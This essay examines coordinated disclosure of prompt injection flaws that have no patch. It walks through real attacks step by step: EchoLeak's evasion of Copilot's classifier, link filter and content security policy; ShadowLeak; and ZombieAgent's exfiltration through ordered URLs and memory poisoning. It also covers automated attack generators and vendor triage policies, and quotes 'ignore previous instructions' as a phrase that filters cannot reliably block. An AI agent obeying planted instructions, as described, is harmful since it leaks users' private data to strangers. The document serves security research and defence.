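# Coordinated disclosure of prompt injection when no patch exists

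## What are prompt injection and coordinated disclosure?

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's. Coordinated disclosure is a practice in which whoever finds a security flaw tells the product's vendor privately, and the two agree on when to make it public. Security researchers developed it for ordinary software bugs, which a vendor can usually remove with a patch, a change that stops the attack however it is worded. They now also use it for prompt injection, even though no patch exists.

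### An injection in an inbox

Prompt injection is easiest to follow in an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can act (send, fetch, run, buy) as well as answer. Suppose an office worker asks an agent with access to her mailbox to summarise the emails that came in overnight. The application around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, her request and the new emails into one long text, the prompt. One email, from a stranger, contains instructions for the model, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to search the mailbox and put the results into a web address.

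The model produces its output from the whole prompt, including the stranger's sentences, and that output may contain a command to run the search. The application runs the command because nothing in it shows that it came from the stranger's text. To get the results, the attacker needs an exfiltration channel, which is any route by which a hijacked system can send data to an attacker. A common one is an image that the application loads from the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the image's address. The worker gets her summary and may not notice anything else.

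*Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a catalogue of attacks that Rehberger demonstrated on AI products, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Instructions in a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox without asking and hide what it found as invisible characters in a link. The user still had to click the link for the data to leak. Microsoft received the report in February 2024 and fixed the flaw that July. Prompt injection can do more than steal data. In other demonstrations by Rehberger, planted text made Google's document assistant show the reader a scam message with a phone number to call, and an email to a Copilot user took effect only when one particular person opened it.

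All of these are cases of *indirect* prompt injection. The attacker has no access to the AI system and places the text in content that the system reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a code comment. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application, for instance to make a company's chatbot reveal its developer's instructions. The target of a direct injection is usually the developer, while an indirect injection can affect a user who only asked for a summary.

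Jailbreaking is often grouped with both. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The user wants the result, and any harm falls on others later. The techniques overlap, since wording that defeats a model's training can also go into a planted email, but jailbreaks and prompt injections raise different problems for disclosure. A jailbreaker doesn't need to be warned about the jailbreak, while an office worker with an agent in her mailbox does need to be warned about prompt injection, and most of what follows concerns people in her position.

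The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the system's exposure, meaning what an attacker could reach or do through it if the injection succeeded. David C advises developers to assume the worst case, that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. An agent that reads mail from strangers, searches old mail and sends new mail has much more exposure than a chatbot with no tools or private data, even if both use the same model.

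No patch exists because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, with no built-in boundary between them for a vendor to repair. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly.

### From private report to publication

Researchers reported prompt injection privately from the start, sending the first report to OpenAI in May 2022. The procedure they used was already decades old. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American body, has passed reports between researchers and vendors since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions. The person who finds a vulnerability keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

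Coordinated disclosure begins with a private report. The researcher writes to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach or several vendors share the flaw, and describes the problem in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The vendor then acknowledges receipt, a seemingly trivial step that often goes wrong. In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued guidance on disclosure programmes with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British partners, according to Jamison's *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). The agencies recommend an answer within two or three business days. CISA itself had failed at this step a few weeks earlier, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). A researcher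 who had found the agency's cloud keys in a public code repository got no reply to nine notification emails, and CISA learned of the leak when a journalist called.

The vendor then triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, how severe the flaw is and who must act. Coordinators also triage, and CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are busy. If the report passes triage, the vendor builds and tests a patch. When other companies have built the faulty component into their own products, CERT/CC and the vendor try to get the patch to them privately before anything becomes public.

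Shortly before publication, the flaw receives a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue organisations use to track vulnerabilities that affect them. Large vendors can often assign these numbers for their own products, and CERT/CC assigns one when a vendor lacks that right or declines to use it. Someone also drafts an advisory telling users what the flaw affects and what they should do. CERT/CC typically shares its draft with the vendor and researcher one to two weeks before publication. The advisories appear on the agreed date, and the researcher is then usually free to publish the technical details. Under the July 2026 guidance, as summarised by Help Net Security, vendors should also avoid silent fixes and blanket non-disclosure agreements, and should never put an advisory behind a paywall.

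ISO/IEC 29147, *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), is an international standard that covers the vendor's side of this exchange. It contains requirements and recommendations for receiving reports and for publishing what users need to know about a remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work in between, such as investigating a report and developing the fix. ISO leaves the length of the wait to others, and the standard's contents list a disclosure timeline among the *optional* parts of a vendor's policy. ISO confirmed the text in 2024 and has marked it for revision. The 2018 edition defines a vulnerability as behaviour or conditions in a system that violate its security policy, written or implied, and it counts oversights in design among the causes. Prompt injection fits this definition, which does not require that a flaw be fixable.

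### How long the wait lasts

The embargo is the period in which the researcher and vendor keep the flaw from the public. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it normally lasts 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch or workaround exists. CERT/CC shortens it if attackers are already using the flaw and extends it if the fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system.

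The best-known figure, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, Google's own included. The team adopted a deadline out of frustration. For more than a decade, Project Zero (2019) recounts, its researchers had let vendors decide when to publish; many fixes took over six months and some never came. (Project Zero reserves the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older arrangement. The usage here is broader and includes reports with a deadline.)

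In 2020, Project Zero published vulnerability details on day 90, whether or not a fix existed, and expected vendors to ship patches early so that users had time to install them. Vendors did not speed up much, and they complained that details came out before most users had updated. Willis (2021) therefore announced a "90+30" policy, which gave vendors 90 days to produce a patch and users 30 more to install it before the details appeared. In an example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor shipped a fix on day 47 and the details were published on day 77. Vendors with no fix by day 90 did not get the extra 30 days, but they could ask for a grace period if they could deliver a fix within another 14 days.

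Project Zero dropped its 90+30 policy on 13 November 2026, though many descriptions of disclosure still give it as the norm. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced a return to a flat 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic announced a similar cut for the flaws it finds in other people's software, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic's new deadlines do not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to it, as Infosecurity Magazine notes in *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, so they do not establish how long a researcher with a prompt injection against Claude should wait.

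| Body | Normal period | Room for slow repairs |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days from the report | Longer if a standard or core component must change |
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days, plus 30 after a fix made in time | 14 days' grace if a fix was imminent |
| Silvanovich, for Project Zero since 13 November 2026 | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | Rare exceptions, as for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown |
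| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | A negotiated timeline for hard-to-deploy software and changes to specifications |

### What the embargo buys, and for whom

The wait gives the vendor time to build a patch and users time to install it, and it is supposed to keep attackers from learning about the flaw in the meantime.

Project Zero's old formula gave vendors 90 days to build a patch and users another 30 to install it, so both periods assumed that a patch was coming. If the vendor cannot build one, the 90 days end without a fix. The 30 days are even less useful. They were meant to cover what Willis (2025) calls the patch gap, which exists because a flaw is only fixed for a user once the update is on that user's device. Many AI assistants run on the vendor's own servers, where even a partial improvement reaches every user at once and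 there is nothing to install. Project Zero has now dropped the 30 days for ordinary software too. Silvanovich argues that attackers with AI tools can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra month mostly gave users a false sense of secrecy.

Keeping attackers unaware of the attack seems to be the only purpose of secrecy that could still apply without a patch. Ordinarily, this is useful because the attack no longer works when the secrecy ends. If the attack works just as well after 90 days, secrecy has only postponed the danger, which may or may not justify its drawbacks.

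Defenders can also rely less than before on attackers not knowing about a bug. Anthropic reports that different finders now discover the same bug more often, though it gives no rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency*, about the company's bug bounty (a programme that pays outside researchers for valid reports), puts duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 level. This is weak evidence about criminals, because the duplicates came from people who chose to report, some of them surely running the same AI tools over the same code. But it does show how quickly a second person can find an undisclosed bug.

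Even policies that promise publication "fixed or not" depend on most flaws being patched. By July 2025, 2,131 flaws that Project Zero had reported under a 90-day deadline had been closed or published, and only 95 of them had become public without a fix. The team defended publishing those 95 partly by saying that a patch usually followed soon after the missed deadline. With prompt injection, publication without a fix is the standard case, and no patch follows.

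Five parties have a stake in disclosure. The researcher finds the flaw and keeps quiet for a time. The vendor makes the model or the product around it, and these may be two companies. The deployer is an organisation that runs an AI application or agent built on someone else's model or product, such as the office worker's employer. The user is the office worker. The attacker is whoever sends the email. Only the researcher and the vendor take part in the agreement, sometimes with a coordinator between them. But BSI, the British standards body, includes users and "dependent" vendors in its list of parties for disclosures involving several vendors, and CERT/CC tries to alert companies further down the chain. Project Zero by default refuses requests from affected organisations to see a report early, because shared reports leak and, in its experience, slow the patch down.

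For an ordinary bug, leaving deployers and users out does them fairly little harm, because there is often not much they could do before the patch arrives, and then they only need to install it. An agent's user, however, could disconnect the mailbox today, and her employer could switch off the agent's ability to send mail, if either knew there was a reason to.

Existing disclosure rules are poorly suited to flaws that have no patch. CERT/CC and Anthropic allow more time for difficult repairs, but extra time does not help when no repair exists. Under the rules that Project Zero described in July 2025, if a vendor said it could not or would not fix a bug, the embargo ended immediately and the team treated the bug as a non-security issue that could be discussed publicly. This makes the information public, but "non-security" is a poor description of a flaw that lets strangers read someone's email.

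Google says that it will answer reports promptly and fix flaws in a sensible time, and in exchange it asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish. With prompt injection, a vendor can still answer promptly and can often change something. But if it cannot fix the flaw, what does the researcher's silence achieve, and does it help the woman with the agent in her inbox?

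## What can a vendor repair when the underlying flaw has no patch?

Most of an AI product is ordinary software built around the language model, and a vendor can repair that software. In several recorded cases, such a repair stopped the reported attack for every user at once. The model could still follow instructions in a stranger's text, though, and researchers soon found another way to exploit that in some products.

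### Why the flaw stays open

The model receives the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. A developer can put labels around a stranger's email to mark it as untrusted, but the labels are tokens too. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions inside the labels, but it can't guarantee that the model never will.

David C explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack that exploits SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website builds its queries by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, the visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The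 database never runs that value as a command, whatever it contains, so the developer doesn't have to guess how an attacker might word an attack.

Language models do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore suggests treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can correct an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage. David C advises against using a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

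One design rule in the essay is that a model handling someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The rule came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the office worker's agent would lose the power to search her mailbox as soon as it opened a stranger's email. This would stop the attack, but the agent could no longer compare the stranger's email with her earlier correspondence, which is the sort of job people want agents for.

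### Four links in an attack

An attack like the one on the office worker has four steps. Untrusted text enters the prompt, the model follows it, the application uses a tool or permission as a result, and data leaves or some other action takes effect. A vendor can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps. Some changes are *deterministic*, meaning that ordinary code enforces them the same way however the attacker words the text. Others are *statistical*, meaning that they make attacks succeed less often, but some wordings may still work.

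| Link | What the vendor can change | How fast | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text enters | Filter out text that looks like an injection | No new model needed | Statistical |
| Untrusted text enters | Exclude outside content, or strip links and images from it | No new model needed, but the product does less | Deterministic |
| The model follows it | Label outside text and add standing instructions to ignore commands in it | No new model needed | Statistical |
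| The model follows it | Train the model on attacks | With the next model | Statistical |
| The application uses a tool or permission | Remove the tool, narrow its access or ask the user first | Quick for a setting, slower for a redesign | Deterministic, apart from the user's answer |
| Data leaves or an action takes effect | Block images, links and requests to unapproved addresses | No new model needed | Deterministic |

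Even changes on the vendor's own servers can be slow. The four repairs to Copilot and ChatGPT described in this section and the last took between about seven weeks and five months from the researcher's report.

Most of the deterministic changes a vendor can make are at the end of the attack chain. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker describes three for an application that lets people chat with their email. The vendor can restrict automatic image loading to a short list of trusted sites, require the user's approval for each email the agent sends, and let the agent fetch only web addresses the user supplied. Rehberger recounts a similar change to Amazon's business assistant Q, which had been leaking data through links, so Amazon stopped the application from displaying them.

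Approval is weaker than it looks in the table. The code always requires it, but a user who gets twenty requests a day may well click "yes" on all of them.

Changes at the start of the chain are less reliable. David C warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Thacker recommends labels and standing instructions, which help, but he says attackers can usually get around them.

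### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak is among the best-documented attacks of this type. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the user clicking anything. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, later compiled a case study from public material without reproducing the attack.

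When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats she can open and adds to the prompt whatever seems relevant. To get the attacker's email included, the researchers wrote a long one that covered many subjects employees ask about, so that some part of it would match the question.

Microsoft ran untrusted incoming text through a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections. The researchers' email passed because they worded its instructions as if for the person receiving it and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such an email inherently difficult to detect, since colleagues send each other instructions all the time.

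The instructions in the email made Copilot pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt and write it into a web address. They also told the supposed human reader not to mention the email, for compliance reasons, so Copilot's answer never said where the instructions came from. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation": text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent.

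The attack needed no unusual tool. It used Copilot's existing permission to read whatever the employee could read, which is what makes Copilot useful to her. Everything in Copilot's prompt was at risk, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched to answer her question.

Microsoft had set up several barriers to stop data from leaving Copilot, and the researchers found a way past each. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter caught only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, and missed links with the address on a separate line. A link still needs a click, so the researchers used the same notation for an image, which a browser loads automatically. The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load things, then blocked the attacker's server. The researchers searched the permitted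 sites and found a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch a page from any site on request, so the browser could reach the attacker's server through Teams.

Aim Labs reported the attack to Microsoft in January. Microsoft had a full fix on its servers in May and published an advisory (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June 2025. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

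Drawing on public reports, Reddy and Gujral describe deterministic repairs. Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications in some contexts. An organisation that keeps all outside email away from Copilot blocks this route of attack completely, but its staff can no longer ask Copilot about messages from customers.

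The weaknesses in the middle of the chain remained. An attacker can still word an email so that a classifier takes it for ordinary business, and a model that reads it alongside internal files can still follow its instructions. Reddy and Gujral matched eight kinds of defence to the steps of the attack. They expect a strict content security policy or a list of allowed addresses to stop the automatic leak, but they do not expect labels around untrusted text to do so. They ran no experiments, but their assessment fits what Microsoft reportedly changed.

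Microsoft had a similar experience a few months earlier. In July 2024 it fixed the Copilot flaw in which Rehberger hid stolen data in a clickable link. By January 2025, Aim Labs had another way to get data out of the same product. Attackers can also use approved addresses to get data out of other companies' products. Tenable, a security company, found that ChatGPT's check for safe addresses accepted links from Microsoft's search engine Bing, and that some of those links could redirect to any site Bing had indexed, including an attacker's.

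Ravia adds that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak. If so, customers who received an early warning could have done little except stop using Copilot, and a private report to Microsoft was the most direct way to protect those who kept using it.

### A repair that did not hold

OpenAI's repairs to ChatGPT in 2025 did not last as well. In June, the security company Radware reported ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research function, which carries out long research tasks and can read a user's Gmail. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) describes an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text. When the user asked for research that involved their inbox, the agent found the instructions, collected private data and opened a web address that contained the data.

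The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request to the attacker also came from there. The user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might show no sign of it. Only OpenAI could block the leak, and it did so in early August, about seven weeks after the report. It told Radware about the fix on 3 September, according to a Radware press release republished by CIO Influence.

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a repair that stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address before opening it. It could still open an address exactly as someone had supplied it, but an attacker could no longer have ChatGPT attach stolen text to the end of a link.

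Radware got around this within two months. In the new attack, ZombieAgent, the email supplied a set of complete web addresses, and ChatGPT opened them in an order that spelled out the stolen data for the attacker. This didn't break the rule because ChatGPT never altered an address.

Radware's description doesn't make clear whether OpenAI enforced the rule in code or trained the model to follow it, but even a perfectly enforced rule would have allowed the attack. OpenAI had banned one way of sending data, while the user needed a guarantee that nothing an outsider could observe would depend on her private data, which is much harder to give. If an attacker can see which of two addresses an agent opens, the choice conveys one bit of information, and enough such choices can convey anything. To prevent this, a vendor would have to block an agent that has read private data from visiting any address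 an attacker can watch, or have the user approve every visit.

A second restriction failed in a similar way. ChatGPT's memory stores facts about the user between conversations, and OpenAI had barred the agent from using that memory in a conversation after it had used connected services such as Gmail. Radware found that the agent could still use memory first and connected services afterward. A file the user shared with ChatGPT could plant instructions in its memory that told it to check the attacker's email for further instructions in later conversations. A single file could therefore cause a leak that continued across conversations.

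Radware reported the ZombieAgent attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles bug reports for vendors. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware (2026) made the attack public on 8 January. According to Particle News' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, OpenAI's new rule stopped the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions. It is broader than the rule it replaced because it restricts where an address comes from as well as what the agent may do to it. But ChatGPT can also read documents, chat messages and code repositories through the same kind of connection, and Radware points out that an attacker could put instructions in any of them.

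Radware sells protection against such attacks, as Aim Security did, so both had a commercial interest in making their findings sound serious. Still, Bugcrowd independently reproduced ZombieAgent, and OpenAI changed its product twice.

### What a report adds to training

A vendor can also use a report to make the model more resistant, by adding the attack to a filter's examples or to the next model's training data. Ravia notes that good collections of real injections are scarce, which is one reason classifiers miss them. A working attack from outside the company could therefore be valuable even if the vendor has already closed the route through which the data leaked.

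A single example adds little to training, however. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that human testers cannot produce attacks in the number and variety that training requires. The company therefore trained a model, GPT-Red, to write them. GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted it and still finished their original task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

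In a test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, while human testers found one in 13%. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake reasoning" attacks, in which the attacker imitates the model's own reasoning. These worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, but they work on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. The results suggest that training on a new type of attack can help a good deal against that type. However, OpenAI was measuring its own models, and fake reasoning attacks are direct injections, not the kind hidden in someone else's email.

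He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested whether a larger collection of attacks makes for better training. They ran two existing attack-writing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three kinds of attack that neither copy had been trained on.

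The copy trained on the larger collection followed the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of the tasks under the most effective of the three attacks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different training method and with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) points out that the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. In the other three comparisons, the gap is only one or two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. The researchers also did not show that training on extra attacks makes a model worse than no training. They chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on the untrained Qwen3-4B. The two collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than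 size.

He and colleagues think the cause was repetition. Once an attack-writing tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that its task is already complete, it can earn further rewards by rewording the trick. To check this, they used a language model to identify the strategies behind each attack and scored, from 0 to 1, how well each collection accounted for attacks it did not contain. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B stopped rising at about 0.20. They then built PIPETTE, a tool that earned an extra reward for strategies it had not used before, and it reached about 0.60. Models trained with the full PIPETTE method followed almost none of the ready-made attacks, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks.

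A report therefore helps a vendor's training team most when it contains a new way of misleading the model. Another rewording of a known trick probably adds little. EchoLeak's email was useful to such a team because it addressed its instructions to a human reader. But the most valuable detail for Microsoft was probably the Teams address, a hole that model training could not have closed.

Training can also make a model less useful. Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21% of ordinary tasks with no attack before retraining, but only 15.46% after one form of training on RL-Hammer's collection, possibly because it had learned to give up whenever a document contained anything resembling an instruction. PIPETTE avoided this drop on Qwen3-4B, which completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

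A vendor can do this training whether or not the public has seen the attack, and once the attack is public, other vendors can train on it too.

### How often injections still succeed

The newest models resist prompt injection far better than those of a year earlier. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a benchmark that gives an attacker repeated attempts at each scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the results from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, followed the attacker's instructions within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) also gives the single-attempt rate and the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

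Several later results are in the same range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every injection test reported. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the October result from OpenAI's own test of indirect injection. Gray Swan's independent comparison of models, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, found the lowest rates in two Google models and a very high rate in an open model from Nvidia. VentureBeat reports the Opus 4.8 system card's results for coding agents with and without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

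| Model | Test | Successful injections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, one attempt | 0.2% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | The Space Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing | 3.7%; none in 129 scenarios with safeguards | The Space Lab |
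| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attempts | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attempts | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The tests used different attacks and tasks, so the table is not a ranking. Resistance also varies among models from the same developer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small and cheap model, resisted attacks less well than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a computer through its graphical interface.

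Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios is impressive, but it comes from statistical defences. Anthropic's safeguards check what the model reads for signs of injection, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they happen. If the scenarios were a random sample of what users encounter, the result would still be compatible with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of all such scenarios. That limit may not apply to real attackers, because they choose their scenarios.

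Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The measured rates are lower, presumably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything. The simple calculation overstates the risk for users with resistant setups and understates it for users with easily attacked ones.

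The average matters more to an attacker with a mailing list. Emailing 100,000 users once each, at a success rate of 0.2%, would produce 200 successes on average. The successes may also cluster, because many users run the same assistant on the same model, and wording that works on one account will often work on others. An attacker can test emails on their own account until one works, then send only that one. A particular email can therefore work often even when the average success rate is low.

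### Is the injection itself the vulnerability?

Security researchers disagree about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. Thacker, who earns bug bounties for flaws in AI products, estimates from experience that about 95% of the time it is only a way to deliver an attack. In his view, the real bug is whatever the application lets the model do after the injection, such as loading an attacker's image or sending an email without approval, and the vendor can fix that.

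His concern is partly practical, because some companies treat any two reports that mention prompt injection as duplicates, even if they describe separate bugs with separate fixes, and don't pay the later reporter. He therefore asks researchers to name the specific bug, for example "unauthorized email sending via AI agent".

In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, a reply to his friend Thacker, Miessler (2025) argues that prompt injection is a vulnerability in its own right. He compares an AI application to the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among crowds. Being close to thousands of strangers still makes the Pope vulnerable, and accepting that risk doesn't remove it. Miessler also points out that SQL injection, which everyone calls a vulnerability, likewise comes from software confusing data with commands. He worries that if people treat this confusion as unavoidable in language models,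 nobody will look for designs that avoid it.

Miessler and Thacker agree on more than their titles suggest. Miessler accepts that a bug bounty report should demonstrate a specific attack and its effect, and Thacker accepts that some injections are vulnerabilities in themselves. Thacker's example is an AI system that reads security logs and raises alarms. An attacker who writes instructions into the logs could make it ignore a break-in. Restricting images or outgoing messages would not help, because the harm comes from the system misjudging what it reads.

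EchoLeak fits Thacker's account well. Microsoft apparently removed the gap in the link filter and the route through Teams without solving prompt injection. Both EchoLeak and Rehberger's earlier attack on Copilot began with an email containing instructions that the model followed. A company that filed them together as "prompt injection" could easily have overlooked the new route through Teams.

Miessler's account better explains what remained after the repair. An attacker who can no longer get data out of Copilot may still influence what it tells the employee. If she asks for a supplier's bank details and Copilot answers from a planted email, she may send money to a thief without any data leaving the company. ChatGPT's history also supports him. Thacker would count ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent as two bugs, each with its own fix, but Radware found the second so soon because the agent still followed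 instructions in a stranger's email.

A report like EchoLeak therefore contains two findings, and an embargo suits only one of them. Microsoft needed time to close the route through Teams, and publishing that route did little harm once it was closed. The other finding is that the model tends to follow text from outsiders, and there was no repair to wait for in January 2025, nor is there one now.

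## How do vendors decide whether a prompt-injection report counts?

An embargo can only help users if the vendor works on the report in the meantime, and it won't do that unless the report passes triage. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and recorded which AI flaws the companies accept, which they refuse and why. The title quotes Google's rules, and a researcher who reports a prompt injection may well get a similar answer.

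### 264 vendors, 14 mentions of prompt injection

The companies came from nine categories of AI product listed by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company, Piao and colleagues searched bug bounty platforms, the web and *security.txt* files, in which website owners state where to report a flaw. They found a policy, or at least a contact address, for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no public channel for reporting flaws, including prompt injections.

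Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers pulled 422 passages from those policies and sorted them by theme. To check consistency, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first author then labelled the rest. The table gives some of the counts.

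| Flaw | Mentions in scope | Mentions out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept prompt injection in 71% of mentions and jailbreaks in 27%. The 71% is weak evidence about the industry as a whole because it represents ten acceptances in only 14 mentions, and one vendor changing its mind would move it by seven percentage points. The sample included 264 companies, most of which have written nothing on the subject.

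The rows for data access and authorization are small but more informative, because no vendor excluded either. If a stranger's email makes an assistant leak a mailbox, the technique is prompt injection, which some vendors exclude, but the result is a data-access flaw, which none of them excluded. Thacker's advice to name the specific bug in a report, and not just "prompt injection", suits these rules.

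Piao and colleagues also counted the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws. Eight vendors wanted a demonstrable impact, and seven excluded behaviour that they expect from a model. Five objected that nobody could reproduce the results consistently. Four, including GitHub, accepted a low risk in exchange for a usable product. Only two, including OpenAI, said that no patch is possible. These counts cover every kind of AI flaw, including jailbreaks and hallucinations, so they don't show how often vendors use each reason against prompt injection.

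"Expected behaviour" is the most ambiguous of these grounds because engineers and users expect different things. Skyscanner, the travel search company, refers to "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Engineers expect a language model to follow a planted instruction now and then, but an office worker whose agent reads her email does not expect it to follow instructions from strangers, and probably nobody has told her that it might. A vendor that closes a report on this ground is also admitting that it expects the behaviour to continue.

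A company's policy is harder to interpret when it doesn't mention AI flaws than when it excludes them. Piao and colleagues classified 115 companies as accepting security reports but having no written position on AI flaws. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was one of them, yet it had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run arbitrary code. Another 49 of the companies take reports through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which have added categories for language-model flaws to their forms. A researcher can select one of these categories without knowing whether the company will accept the report.

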